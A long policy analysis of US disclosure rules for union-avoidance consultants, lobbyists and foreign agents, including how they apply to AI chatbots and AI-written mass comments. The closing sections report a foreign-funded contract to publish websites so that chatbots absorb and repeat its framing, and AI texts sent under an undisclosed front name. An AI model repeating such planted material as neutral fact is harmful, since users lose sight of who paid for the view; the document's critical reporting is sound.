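In 1980 a House subcommittee called the reporting rules a "virtual dead letter" and asked the Department to apply them to consultants who ran campaigns from behind the scenes. In a 1984 report, *The Forgotten Law*, the subcommittee criticised the Department for not acting. LaborLab's *Alarming Rate of Delinquent Filings by Labor Relations Consultants Threatens Worker Rights* (2024) found that only 62% of the consultants in its sample had filed Form LM-21.

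Forty years later, the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions in *OLMS Can Do More to Protect Workers' Rights to Unionize* (2024). The office that runs the reporting system had requested the audit. Between January 2021 and August 2023, only 428 employers and 211 consultants reported any persuasion, and many of them filed late.

| Form | Reports received | Late | Share late |
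|---|---|---|---|
| LM-10 (employers) | 537 | 265 | 49% |
| LM-20 (consultants) | 1,458 | 1,211 | 83% |
| LM-21 (consultants' finances) | 250 | 118 | 47% |

The figure of 83% matters most to workers, because it concerns the only form that is likely to be due before a vote.

The number of reports missing altogether is harder to determine. The auditors found no matching report from 605 employers that consultants had named. However, they compared exact names, so an employer listed with "Inc." on one form and without it on the other would count as missing. The same method produced 1,478 missing consultants from only 537 employer reports, nearly three per report, which suggests that spelling variations and duplicates inflated the count. The figure of 605 is probably too high as well, by an unknown amount.

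The auditors also estimated that employers had hired consultants in about 825 of the roughly 1,100 union campaigns in 2021. This estimate is better evidence of how much the exemption leaves out than of how many people broke the law, since a consultant who stayed away from the workers may not have owed a report.

The Department can sue for a missing report but cannot fine anyone, and officials told the auditors that they had not prosecuted wilful violations because wilfulness is so hard to prove. An employer who wants to keep a consultant's work undisclosed until after the vote therefore risks very little by filing late.

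Tips from the public did not make up for this. The auditors examined 78 tips that the office had logged between April 2022 and August 2023. Staff had referred eight to enforcement, and two of those led to a case. The auditors then submitted two tips of their own. The office replied promptly to both but did not log them or follow them up. The office accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but argued that the auditors had understated how much the law limited its work.

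Since January 2025, employers and consultants have had to give their federal employer identification numbers, so officials no longer need to rely on matching names. The Department of Labor's *Revisions to Forms LM-10, 20, 21, and Technical Revision to Form LM-1* also requires lead consultants to name the subcontractors who did the work.

Compliance still appears to be poor. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. employers spend more than $1.5 billion annually on union avoidance* (2026) reports that LaborLab counted 153 employers that had filed for 2024, and that 57% of the employers LaborLab knew to owe a report had not filed one by June 30, 2025, three months after the deadline. If the 153 are the other 43%, LaborLab knew of about 356 employers that owed a report.

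LaborLab campaigns against these consultants, but anyone can repeat its basic method, which is to compare the lists of people who filed different forms. The method avoids the problem with the figure of 825 because it starts from agreements that somebody has already reported. For the same reason, it misses any campaign that neither the employer nor the consultant reported. When only the consultant has filed, workers can still find out about the agreement but usually not the total cost.

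Ignorance cannot explain all of the missing reports. In its 2024 analysis of Form LM-21, LaborLab found 57 consultants who had reported agreements in 2021 but still had not filed the form for that year. Fourteen of them had filed it in the year before or after, so they evidently knew about it.

The Department of Labor's *Historical Filing Data* shows that reports on Form LM-20 rose from 310 in the 2020 fiscal year to 1,092 in 2024, with no change to the advice exemption, then fell to 920 in 2026. Employers' reports of persuader agreements fell from 313 in the 2025 fiscal year to 216 in 2026. The totals count reports by the year they were received, not the year they cover, so they cannot be used to check LaborLab's figure of 153.

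### Estimates of the total

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for stronger union rights, estimates that US employers spend about $1.7 billion a year on avoiding unions.

1. For consultants, it took its own estimate of $338 million a year for 2014 to 2017 and adjusted it for inflation, giving $442 million in 2025 dollars.

2. For law firms, it looked at the six with the largest shares of cases before the National Labor Relations Board. It multiplied each firm's revenue by the share of its lawyers who work in its labour practice, then halved the result because many of them also do other work. The total was $282 million. Since these firms handled 19.1% of the Board's cases, it divided by 0.191 to estimate the revenue of all such practices, which came to $1.48 billion.

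3. It assumed that half of the $442 million went to lawyers whom it had already counted, and added the other half, $221 million.

The estimate depends mostly on the institute's decision to count half of the law firms' revenue as labour relations work, a share it describes as conservative but does not base on data. The total would be just under $1 billion if the share were a quarter, and about $2.4 billion if it were three-quarters. The institute also assumes that every other firm earns as much per case as the six large ones, some of whose partners charge well over $1,000 an hour. Smaller firms probably charge less, which would make the estimate too high.

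The larger difficulty is that a labour practice also bargains with established unions and defends employers against legal charges. Some of that work may frustrate a union, but it isn't persuasion, and a report on persuasion spending would not cover it under any reading of the Act. The $442 million is closer to the law's subject, but it is older evidence, because the institute updated it only for prices, not for changes in the number of campaigns or in how often employers hire help.

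The forms give firmer figures for individual employers. Amazon reported paying consultants $26,640,897, according to a LaborLab analysis published by the institute. Among the ten employers selected, the hospital group UnityPoint Health reported the next-largest sum, $2.1 million. The institute's table lists the amounts as payments for work in 2025, but its source note refers to forms received in 2025, which would mostly cover 2024.

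Amazon's total would buy about 7,000 days of a consultant's time at the $3,800 a day that Prime Healthcare agreed to pay, or enough for 19 consultants to work every day of the year. Amazon's actual rates may differ, but the figure gives workers and reporters a sense of scale they could not get from the company's messages. Amazon's total is about 6% of the institute's estimate of national spending on consultants, so either Amazon's spending is unusually high or the estimate is low.

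Amazon's total leaves out lawyers who only gave advice and the work of the company's own staff, including any AI tools they built.

### Longer forms for large unions

In the 2026 fiscal year, unions filed about 20,400 annual financial reports, compared with the 216 persuader reports from employers. The gap is partly by design, because every union that the Act covers has to file each year, while an employer only has to file after doing something reportable. Union reports also have a different purpose, which is to let members check what their leaders do with their dues.

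The gap in detail is growing for the biggest unions. The Department of Labor's *Form LM-2 Long Form Final Rule* (2026), published on June 1, requires unions with annual receipts of $40 million or more to complete a new form with 32 schedules. The Department expects this to affect about 100 unions, and the first reports are due after June 30, 2027. Smaller unions get some relief, as the threshold for the standard detailed report, Form LM-2, rises from $250,000 in annual receipts to $350,000.

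Under the same rule, unions that file the standard Form LM-2 no longer have to divide their payments to officers and staff by type of work. That breakdown was useful for comparing unions with employers because it gave a rough idea of how much paid time went into representing workers, including organising.

Critics of unions also want more disclosure. The National Right to Work Foundation, which opposes compulsory union membership, objected to raising the reporting threshold because unions sometimes pay people to take a job and win over their colleagues, a practice known as salting. The foundation argued that Form LM-2 is often the only way for workers to find out. Unions make much the same argument about consultants, and it is a good one in both cases, because people deciding how to vote have reason to know if somebody is paying the person trying to persuade them.

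LaborLab objects to the enforcement as much as to the forms. Its *Widening Divide* cites a 2025 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that unions' on-time filing had improved by 10% over five years. LaborLab credits programmes in which the Department helps unions to comply, and asks for the same approach to employers and consultants. This seems sensible, because there are far fewer of them than there are unions.

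### What the PRO Act would change

The Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act would rewrite much of US labour law. According to the Economic Policy Institute, which supports the bill, it would narrow the advice exemption and require employers and consultants to disclose their agreements promptly. It would also introduce civil penalties for employers who violate workers' rights, limit employers' role in union elections and create a procedure for reaching a first contract.

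The main legal objection to the 2016 rule was that the Department had read the word "advice" too narrowly. Congress could remove that objection by defining the word in a new statute. It could not settle the constitutional objection this way, and the bar would again raise its concerns about confidentiality.

Earlier deadlines could matter more to workers than a narrower exemption, since most consultants miss the current 30-day limit. But consultants could easily ignore a shorter deadline if there were no fine for missing it, and penalties for violating workers' rights are separate from fines for late reports. The current bill, H.R. 20, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

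## AI messages to workers during union campaigns

Researchers have documented employers arguing against unions through work apps, text messages and email. There is very little evidence that any employer has used a chatbot for this. If an employer did, its duty to report under section 203 would depend on who built the chatbot, who ran it and who wrote its instructions.

### Messages through apps that workers must use

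Reiber and colleagues use "screaming" for digital technology that amplifies an employer's anti-union messages. They collected 142 documents on the three union campaigns they studied, including news reports, academic accounts, legal filings and organisers' reflections. They counted 24 instances of screaming: ten at Amazon, eight at Starbucks and six at Boston University.

The clearest case is Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers first voted on a union in 2021. Amazon sent anti-union notifications to their phones through A to Z, an app they needed for their jobs. It also sent emails and texts, often with a link to its campaign website, and put up large screens that warned against signing union cards. One worker recalled messages arriving "in the middle of the night". The workers rejected the union by 1,798 votes to 738, although the result is still in dispute. The count does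 not show how much the app contributed, because Amazon used many other tactics.

Starbucks sent mass texts and directed baristas to a website that told them a union could "require you to pay union dues". At Boston University, the provost's office emailed the wider university community to argue, among other things, that graduate work was not labour. The university refused to give the union its members' contact details, according to labour board documents that Reiber and colleagues reviewed, so the union could not reply as easily.

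Reiber and colleagues deliberately left out employers' statements, and the first author helped organise the Boston University campaign. There is little reason to doubt that the messages went out, but the claim that they overwhelmed workers comes mostly from the union side.

None of this required AI. A notification gives every worker the same text, whereas a chatbot in the same app could answer each worker's questions for little more than the cost of generating the replies. The UK experiments suggest that the chatbot would be more persuasive.

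### Surveillance and replacement

Most of what people describe as AI union-busting is surveillance. Frerick and colleagues list 20 cases from 2021 to 2026 in an appendix, and none involves a chatbot that argues with workers about a union. Seven come from a single 2024 news article about software that gauges the mood of employees' messages, and an employer might use that software for reasons unrelated to unions. Only two cases clearly involve an employer making its case to workers, the Starbucks texts and the video calls about a coming election at the hospital group UnityPoint.

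Surveillance could still help an employer persuade workers. In 2021 the firm IRI Consultants compiled details of hospital workers' finances, families and temperaments, and scored the workers on how likely they were to support a union. Frerick and colleagues warn that a consultant could use the same information to find the people who are easiest to persuade. That is plausible, though personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive in the UK experiments. Such information would probably be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for deciding what to say.

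Other cases concern using AI to do workers' jobs rather than to message them. Chang (2023) reported in *Tech@Work* that after helpline staff at the US National Eating Disorders Association unionised, the association dismissed them and introduced a chatbot for people seeking help, which soon malfunctioned. At Boston University, a leaked email suggested that generative AI could give students feedback during the graduate workers' strike. The university denied any such plan, and Reiber and colleagues found no evidence that it did so.

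### Reports of anti-union chatbots

The most direct claim that employers already use chatbots comes from Union Label, a department of the main US union federation, the AFL-CIO. Its April 2025 article *Chatbots: The New Frontline of Union Busting* describes automated accounts that reply to workers' posts with anti-union messages, flood union hashtags and pose as colleagues who oppose the union. But the article names no employer, contractor or campaign. Its only identifiable example is a bot on the social network X that promoted DOGE, the federal government's cost-cutting programme.

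The claim has since spread to State of AI, a 2026 briefing for company lawyers, which cites the article as a description of what employers do during campaigns and rates it as useful for documenting their tactics. The AFL-CIO's October 2025 guidelines are more cautious. According to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025), they call for a ban on AI surveillance that could contribute to union-busting, a demand that concerns a risk rather than a reported case.

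The lack of a named case is only weak evidence that employers are not running fake accounts, because such accounts are designed to be hard to trace. Reiber and colleagues learned many of their most important facts from leaks and legal proceedings. The lack of a case is somewhat better evidence that employers are not using chatbots inside work apps, since hundreds of workers would see one and could take screenshots.

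Employers' advisers do not openly recommend persuasive chatbots either. Morgan Lewis' *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026), a guide from a law firm that advises management, covers tracking morale, analysing union contracts and monitoring pay. The closest it comes to persuasion is AI "virtual focus groups" that collect employees' concerns, and it warns that these could bypass a union's right to bargain. However, a law firm might not advertise more aggressive uses.

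Consultants openly sell employers help to influence what general-purpose chatbots tell workers, and sell similar help to election campaigns. Brunswick Group tells employers to ask AI systems how the company treats its workers, and then to publish material steadily, because "Repetition matters". It asserts that these systems favor volume, repetition and emotional clarity, but offers no test of this. Its advice does not show that any employer has changed the answers workers receive.

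### Unions' chatbots

Unions have been more open about their own use of AI. LRI Online's *How Labor Unions Are Leveraging AI to Level Up* (2025), an article from a labour relations consultancy, reports that unions use chatbots to answer questions, explain contracts and recruit members, but it gives no figures. Its one specific example is a chatbot that the Service Employees International Union was developing with a non-profit, The Workers Lab, to make contracts easier to understand. In Britain, TUC's *Augmenting union education with AI* describes a tool built for the civil service union PCS, whose representatives use it to practise recruitment conversations but still hold the real ones themselves.

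A company that builds a chatbot for a union does not have to file a report under section 203, which covers agreements with employers. The union would instead include the payment as spending in its annual financial report.

### Four arrangements under section 203

The law is clear that the duty to report falls on a "person". The Department of Labor's instructions define that term to include individuals and corporations, so the company behind a chatbot can owe a report, though the chatbot itself can't. A person "undertakes" persuasion by agreeing to do it or to have it done. The "direct contact" test, however, comes from the Department, and those words do not appear in section 203.

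No court or agency appears to have applied the section to a chatbot. In the table, "settled" means the answer follows from the statute or the Department's current guidance, and "interpretation" means the answer is an argument based on those sources that a court could reject.

| Arrangement | Agreement to persuade workers? | Direct contact? | Exemption | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant's staff write a script and managers deliver it | Yes | No | Advice, unless the consultant directs the managers | Usually not (settled) |
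| A consultant runs a chatbot that talks to workers | Yes | Probably | Probably none | Probably (interpretation) |
| A software firm licenses a general chatbot, which the employer instructs | Probably not | Unclear | Advice fits poorly, but the firm may not need it | Probably not (interpretation) |
| The employer's own staff build a chatbot | No | No outside persuader | Regular staff | Not for persuasion by regular staff (settled) |

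#### A script for managers

A consultant's script that the employer is free to reject usually falls under the advice exemption. But the Department of Labor requires a report if the consultant, with the employer's authority, directs what supervisors do to persuade workers. Both rules apply whether or not the consultant drafted the script with AI.

An app that suggests a supervisor's next sentence during a conversation with a worker is harder to classify. The suggestions look like advice if the supervisor can ignore them. But if the employer orders supervisors to follow them, the consultant who runs the app is arguably directing the supervisors and should report. Rewriting a company's public FAQs so that chatbots repeat them would probably count as advice, because the employer decides whether to publish them.

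#### A chatbot run by a consultant

The main reason for calling a consultant's draft advice is that the employer is free to reject it. With the chatbot, the employer approved only the instructions, not the replies that workers read. That weakens one argument the consultant who runs it could make, that the employer approved the chatbot before launch as it might approve a video. The consultant could also argue that nobody from the firm meets a worker.

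The Department's position in *International Union, United Auto. Workers of America v. Dole*, a 1989 appeal, also supports the argument for reporting. The Department distinguished drafts that an employer may reject from cases where a consultant has direct contact with employees or "himself engages in the persuader activity". A firm that operates the chatbot is itself engaging in the persuader activity, even if direct contact requires a human being. The court upheld the Department's treatment of drafts, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, but the case concerned lawyers and personnel policies, so it is only an analogy.

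The answer might be different for a chatbot that can only choose among replies the employer has individually approved. It would work much like a searchable leaflet, so the consultant would have a better claim to the advice exemption.

If any part of an agreement is reportable, the consultant must report all of it, so a firm that advises managers and also runs the chatbot can't leave out the advice. A developer the consultant hires may also have to file if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the work comes from an agreement with an employer. But Form LM-20 has no field for the chatbot's instructions or the number of conversations. The public would see the instructions only if they were part of the attached contract.

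#### A licensed chatbot

Suppose a hospital licenses a general chatbot to answer personnel questions, and its managers add instructions about the union. The U.S. Code covers an employer's agreement with any "independent contractor or organization", so the software firm need not be a labour consultant. However, persuading employees must be an object of the activities the firm undertakes, and a firm that sells the same product to thousands of customers has probably undertaken only to supply software. Such a firm would not need the exemption for advice, which fits poorly because running a chatbot is not giving advice.

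A union lawyer could reply that the statute covers indirect persuasion and that the firm's computers compose every answer, while a printer or a telephone company never writes its customers' messages. This argument is serious, but accepting it would make a software firm responsible for instructions it may never have seen. A sensible limit would be to require a report only if the firm knows what the chatbot is for. The Department already applies a similar test to subcontractors, though not to firms that deal directly with the employer.

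The firm's position weakens if it writes the anti-union instructions, tests which arguments work on employees or adjusts the chatbot during the campaign. According to *What Do DOL's Final 'Persuader' Rules Mean For Employers?*, a summary by the law firm Whiteford, Taylor & Preston, the 2016 rule would have covered persuasive material supplied to an employer in electronic form. Under the current reading, a firm that writes the instructions and submits them for approval could still call them advice.

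A consultant could take advantage of this by writing the chatbot's instructions, letting the employer approve them and having the employer's IT department run the chatbot. Workers would have the same conversations, but the consultant would have a good argument for not filing a disclosure report.

#### A chatbot built by the employer's own staff

When a hospital's regular employees build and run the chatbot, no outside party has agreed to persuade anyone, and the employees' pay is exempt from reporting. The exemption covers only "regular" employees, so it excludes a developer hired from outside for the campaign. If that developer also runs the chatbot, the case for a report is about as strong as it is for a consultant.

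Spending intended to coerce workers is reportable, but this rule would rarely cover a chatbot's mistakes. If a hospital's chatbot wrongly told a nurse that her ward would close if the union won, the hospital might have broken labour law, but it wouldn't have to report its spending on the chatbot unless that spending was at least partly intended to coerce workers.

The hospital might also pay nurses to praise it online so that AI systems pick up their posts. Brunswick recommends "credible employee advocacy", though not payment for it. If the hospital paid the nurses to persuade their colleagues about the union, it would have to report the payments unless it told those colleagues about them.

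### Records of what workers ask

A chatbot also collects information. If nurses ask it about dues, strikes or how to vote, managers could learn from its logs which wards are interested in the union. Section 203 separately covers agreements to supply an employer with information about employees' activities in connection with a labour dispute, and the Act defines a dispute broadly enough to include a disagreement over union representation. A software firm that agreed to send the hospital a weekly summary of union questions might therefore have to report, even if it had no part in the persuasion.

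The employer may also have a duty to report. It must disclose spending meant at least partly to obtain such information, unless the information is only for use in legal proceedings. The exemption for regular staff covers their pay but not a licence fee or a computing bill. It is uncertain whether a private question to a chatbot counts as an employee's "activity", and keeping ordinary logs to fix errors probably would not create a duty. But if the hospital bought the software partly to find out where the union had support, it might have to report that spending even though its own staff wrote every argument the chatbot used.

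## Lobbying and foreign-agent registers

A hospital that wants to change federal labour law, rather than win one union vote, has to persuade officials, so different reporting rules apply. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers people who contact federal officials for a client. Whether it applies depends partly on how much working time a person spends on lobbying, which AI can reduce. The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people who work for foreign interests, including those who address only the public. Disclosure under this act has already made public a contract to influence chatbots.

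### The 1946 law

The Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946 created the first general federal register of lobbyists. Anyone paid to influence the passage or defeat of legislation in Congress had to register and file quarterly reports of money received and spent.

In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld the Act but read it narrowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, groups did not have to register if they spent their own money to lobby Congress directly, or if their principal purpose was something other than lobbying. A car maker, for example, could argue that its principal purpose was making cars. The Act also did not cover lobbying of the executive branch, which writes the detailed regulations.

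In 1950, 312 organisations reported spending $10.3 million. By 1954 this had fallen to 225 organisations and $4.3 million, and in 1966 it was still only 296 organisations and $4.7 million. The ruling came in mid-1954, so it can't explain the whole fall, but it probably helps explain why reporting never recovered.

In 1991 Congress's auditors compared the register with a commercial directory of Washington representatives and found that roughly 10,000 of the 13,500 people and organisations listed had not registered. When they interviewed a small sample of those who had not registered, about three-quarters said they contacted members of Congress or their staff. Many of them may have been complying with the law as the Court had interpreted it, which was a good reason to replace the law.

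### Who counts as a lobbyist now

Under the 1995 Act, a person is a lobbyist for a client only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The client pays for the person's services.
- The person makes more than one lobbying contact, which means a spoken, written or electronic communication with certain federal officials about legislation, regulations, contracts or appointments.
- The person's lobbying reaches the 20% share of working time for that client.

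Since January 2025, a lobbying firm has not had to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. Congress set these thresholds at $2,500 and $10,000 in 2007, and they rise with inflation. The 2007 thresholds were equivalent, as an annual rate, to the earlier ones of $5,000 and $20,000, because Congress also shortened the reporting period from six months to three. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless describes the change as a reduction.

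Reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. They list the client, the issues, the agencies or houses of Congress the lobbyists contacted, and the estimated income or spending. Lobbyists do not have to attach the contract or copies of what they sent, so the public learns roughly how much a company spent on a tax bill but not what its lobbyists argued.

The 20% test can miss lobbying done with AI because it counts human hours. Suppose a consultant works 100 hours for a client in one quarter, with five spent talking to officials, 20 preparing for those conversations and 75 on unrelated work. Preparation counts as lobbying, so lobbying takes up 25% of the consultant's time and the consultant has to register. If AI cuts the preparation to five hours, lobbying takes up ten hours out of 85, or about 12%. The consultant then no longer counts as a lobbyist, even though the officials hear the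 same arguments at the same length.

An AI system that emails congressional staff by itself would fit the Act even less well. The definition of a contact includes electronic messages, but only an individual can be a lobbyist, and the consultant who set up the system might have spent only an afternoon on it. The government could argue that the consultant made a contact each time the system sent a message. Even if a court agreed, the consultant could still stay below the 20% threshold by doing enough other work for the client.

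### Measuring shadow lobbying

Shadow lobbying is paid work to influence government, done by people who do not register. It can be legal, since the Act exempts anyone who does not meet all three conditions. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much influence the register misses, rather than how many people break the law.

The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas studied the professional biographies of a random sample of people listed in a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists. About half had not reported any lobbying in 2012. The auditors used a similar method in 1991, and it had the same weakness. A biography can show that someone sells influence for a living, but not whether that person contacted officials twice or spent a fifth of their time lobbying.

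d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, looked at money instead. They identified former members of Congress and senior congressional staff who joined firms with large lobbying practices but did not register. They then checked what happened to each firm's lobbying revenue when such a person arrived or left. Revenue rose by 10% to 20% after an arrival.

Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, joined the law firm Alston and Bird as a policy adviser. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005. Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016, nearly 12 years after leaving Congress and after working for three firms with large lobbying practices.

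D'Este and colleagues tested two other explanations for the extra revenue. Revenue rose when the recruits from Congress arrived, which counts against a gradual trend in growing firms that were hiring more people of every kind. New staff probably did not raise revenue just by freeing up the registered lobbyists' time, because unregistered recruits who had never worked in Congress brought no similar increase.

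The former officials added about as much revenue as a registered lobbyist of median skill. If they all obeyed the 20% rule, they did so while spending less than a fifth of their time for each client on lobbying. D'Este and colleagues conclude that the officials were either exceptionally good at the job or, in many cases, over the limit. But clients may have paid for a famous name on the firm's letterhead while registered colleagues did the lobbying, since revenue data don't show who contacted whom.

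The study values the unregistered officials' contribution at $149 million, or about 1.8% of the revenue of all large lobbying firms. The researchers consider this a lower bound because they left out companies' own staff, think tanks and political consultancies. They also point out that the 2007 reforms and later White House rules restricted the careers of registered lobbyists, which gave people a new reason to avoid registering.

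### Why official reviews miss people who never register

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviews compliance with the Act every year by selecting a random sample of filed reports and asking the lobbyists for supporting documents. Most can back up the income and spending they reported, according to d'Este and colleagues, but many leave out previous government jobs that they should have listed.

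The auditors sample filed reports, so their sample can't include anyone who never filed one. They acknowledge this, and note that Congress did not ask them to look for people who failed to register. They could compare the register with outside lists, as they did in 1991, but they would then need evidence of contacts and working hours, which usually only the people concerned have. Nobody else routinely checks the 20% calculation.

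Prosecutors have seldom enforced the Act. In 2014 the Office of Congressional Ethics, which investigates complaints about the House of Representatives, referred an organisation to federal prosecutors for failing to register. News reports described it as the first such referral since the Act passed almost two decades earlier, and d'Este and colleagues knew of no other by 2023. In 2015 the Carmen Group, a lobbying firm, agreed to pay $125,000 to settle a case about unreported lobbying. A consultant deciding whether lobbying took up 18% or 22% of the quarter therefore has little reason to fear prosecution for choosing the wrong figure.

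### Campaigns that stir up the public

A firm that only urges the public to write to Congress makes no lobbying contacts, so the 1995 Act does not cover its work, however much it charges. The 1946 Act was broader on this point. In *Harriss*, the Supreme Court listed "an artificially stimulated letter campaign" among the pressures on Congress that the earlier Act was meant to expose.

In January 2007 the Senate considered a proposal to close this gap by covering firms that received or spent at least $25,000 in a quarter for paid efforts to get the public to contact officials. The proposal exempted messages to an organisation's own members and appeals to fewer than 500 people. The Senate removed it from the bill by 55 votes to 43.

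Opponents on the left and the right, including the American Civil Liberties Union and anti-abortion groups, argued that urging fellow citizens to write to a senator is political speech at its most basic. They also argued that a small group that hired a mailing firm might give up rather than risk penalties for a mistake on a form. Supporters replied that the duty would fall on paid firms above a substantial threshold and would leave every citizen free to write. That answers much of the concern about volunteers but less of the concern about unpopular causes, whose supporters may not want their payments made public.

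AI has made the excluded work much cheaper. At the model prices assumed earlier, writing 20,000 different comments of about 300 words each would cost roughly $180. Officials used to spot organised campaigns by their identical form letters, but AI can word each one differently. The sponsor still has to pay to find people who will put their names to the comments. A campaign of 20,000 comments within one quarter would have exceeded the 2007 threshold if finding each person cost more than $1.25.

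A sponsor can also avoid the cost of reaching people by using their names without permission, which was possible before AI. In 2021, the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 federal internet rule were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for about 8.5 million of the fake comments, or roughly 50 cents each.

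In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a public affairs consultant had run a campaign through CiviClick, a company whose software uses AI to help people write to officials. When the agency contacted a small sample of the listed senders, a few replied that they had not written the emails.

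A few denials are not enough to establish how many of the 20,000 emails were sent without permission, and people who used the software willingly were entitled to do so. It is also unclear whether the emails changed any votes on the board. But the federal register would be little help in finding the sponsor. The Act does not apply to a regional agency, and even at a federal agency it exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding. The rationale is that such comments are already public, which made sense when the name on a comment usually showed who had written it.

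### What foreign agents must file

The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who act in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal, which can be a government, a political party, a company or a person. Congress passed it in 1938 out of concern about Nazi and Communist propaganda, so it has covered public persuasion from the start. It defines political activity to include attempts to influence "any section of the public within the United States" on policy, so someone who never meets an official may still have to register.

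An agent has to register within ten days of taking on the role, and before doing any of the work. There is no minimum payment and no test of working time. The agent then has to file several kinds of record with the Department of Justice:

- A copy of every written contract with the foreign principal, including later changes, and the terms of any oral agreement.
- A statement every six months, due within 30 days, of money received and spent.
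- Copies of the material sent to the public, generally within 48 hours, with a disclaimer on the material itself that names the agent and the foreign principal.

The Department publishes all of this online. The rules are much stricter than those for domestic lobbyists, and the resulting disclosures are the main reason anyone outside the project knows about Israel's campaign to influence chatbots.

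### The Clock Tower X contract

Clock Tower X, a company run by former Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered as a foreign agent on September 18, 2025, for work on behalf of Israel (Sludge, 2025). Its contract with Havas, an international advertising group, paid $6 million for work until the end of the year.

The contract, which the magazine Responsible Statecraft quoted from the filing, called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". In other words, the company would publish material in the hope that chatbots such as ChatGPT would absorb it and repeat its view of events. At least 80% of the content had to target young adults, with at least 50 million impressions a month. Parscale was also to bring Israel's messages into the programmes of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where he is an executive.

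Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* found that a December filing had raised the project's value to $9 million. Drawing on roughly 100 filings, the article also identified nine brands the company used, including a site on trade, one on religious ties and two that presented themselves as fact-checkers. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* later counted 11 websites.

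In June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an update with a schedule of seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, totaling $31.5 million. It had already received more than $15 million by the time of an earlier filing. Together these sums roughly match the $46.5 million given in Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026).

The June update gives the price but much less detail about the work. It labels every payment "Digital Advertising", describes the services as strategic communications and media, and never mentions chatbots, the most unusual part of the job. The public knows about the chatbot plan because Havas and Clock Tower X happened to write it into the first contract, which the law required them to attach. A vaguer contract might also have satisfied the law.

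### Following the money to an AI texting firm

On January 7, 2026, a woman in Alabama received a text from "John with Friends for Peace" asking for her views on Israel. They exchanged messages for three days. Responsible Statecraft's *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts* found no sign that the group existed and traced the messages to Parscale's contract. The opening text did not mention that Israel was paying for it. Americans received millions of such texts, according to Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation.

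According to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026), a later filing showed that Clock Tower X had passed about $13 million to other companies. This included $6 million to SparkFire, whose AI holds text conversations with people and uses their replies to tailor later messages. A political consultant's firm received almost $5 million, and a Salem Media subsidiary received more than $500,000 for advertisements. A lobbyist's quarterly report would not normally include such a breakdown.

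SparkFire advertises a "conversion rate" of 45%, which The Intercept took to mean that almost half of recipients were persuaded. This marketing claim would far exceed the effects in the UK experiments, where people had agreed to take part, and the company may be counting something easier to achieve than a changed opinion. A spokesperson told Calcalist that human employees were involved throughout and communicated directly with recipients. If so, the payments do not show how much of the persuasion came from AI.

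The information arrived late for the people who received the texts. The Department of Justice's index lists a six-monthly statement from Clock Tower X on May 18, more than four months after the woman in Alabama heard from "John". Under the normal deadlines, a payment made at the start of a six-month period can go undisclosed for about seven months.

### Did the chatbots change their answers?

Drop Site News analyzed chatbot answers and training data and concluded that the campaign was working. Disinformation experts reviewed its analysis. In one test, described in Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026), a reporter asked a chatbot whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. It answered "Yes", and the first source it cited was one of Clock Tower X's websites. But the Washington Examiner could not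 get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites.

These results are compatible, since chatbots differ and their search results change from day to day. A citation shows that the material can reach users through a chatbot, which matters because most of the sites attract only a few hundred visitors a month. But the chatbot might have given the same answer without the material. A better test would be to ask a chatbot the same questions many times, with and without the sites in its search results, and compare the answers. Parscale's team has said it is seeing success but has not released any data.

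The websites carry the required disclaimer. One article that Clock Tower X filed with the Department ends with a notice that the company distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel. The law was written for leaflets and broadcasts, where the label stayed with the message, but a chatbot may repeat the article's argument without the notice. As The Intercept points out, a user would have to ask for sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to find out who had paid.

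Parscale told the Washington Examiner that reporters had uncovered nothing, because the filings disclosed the companies and their activities. He also argued that correcting false information in AI systems is ethical because so many people now rely on them. Israel's supporters add that the campaign responds to similar efforts by Iran and pro-Palestinian groups. Parscale's first point is largely right about the websites, and their disclosure is good evidence that the register works when an agent complies. The point is less convincing for the texts, because recipients had no reason to search a government register for a group called Friends for Peace.

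### Why other registers would have missed it

Suppose an American gas company hired the same firm to build the same kind of websites about home heating. The firm would not contact any federal official, so it would have nothing to report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. If the company also hired a registered lobbyist, the quarterly reports would cover only the lobbyist's work. The labour law discussed earlier requires consultants to attach contracts, but it would probably treat employer-approved website copy as exempt advice.

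The foreign-agent law covered the project because it depends on the relationship between the agent and the foreign principal. It applies whether the agent talks to people, publishes websites or writes for chatbots, and however many hours the work takes. That makes it better suited to AI than a law that counts contacts or working time. Attached contracts also help because they can reveal methods the form's designers never thought of, such as writing for chatbots, which no official would have listed on a form in 1938 or 1995.

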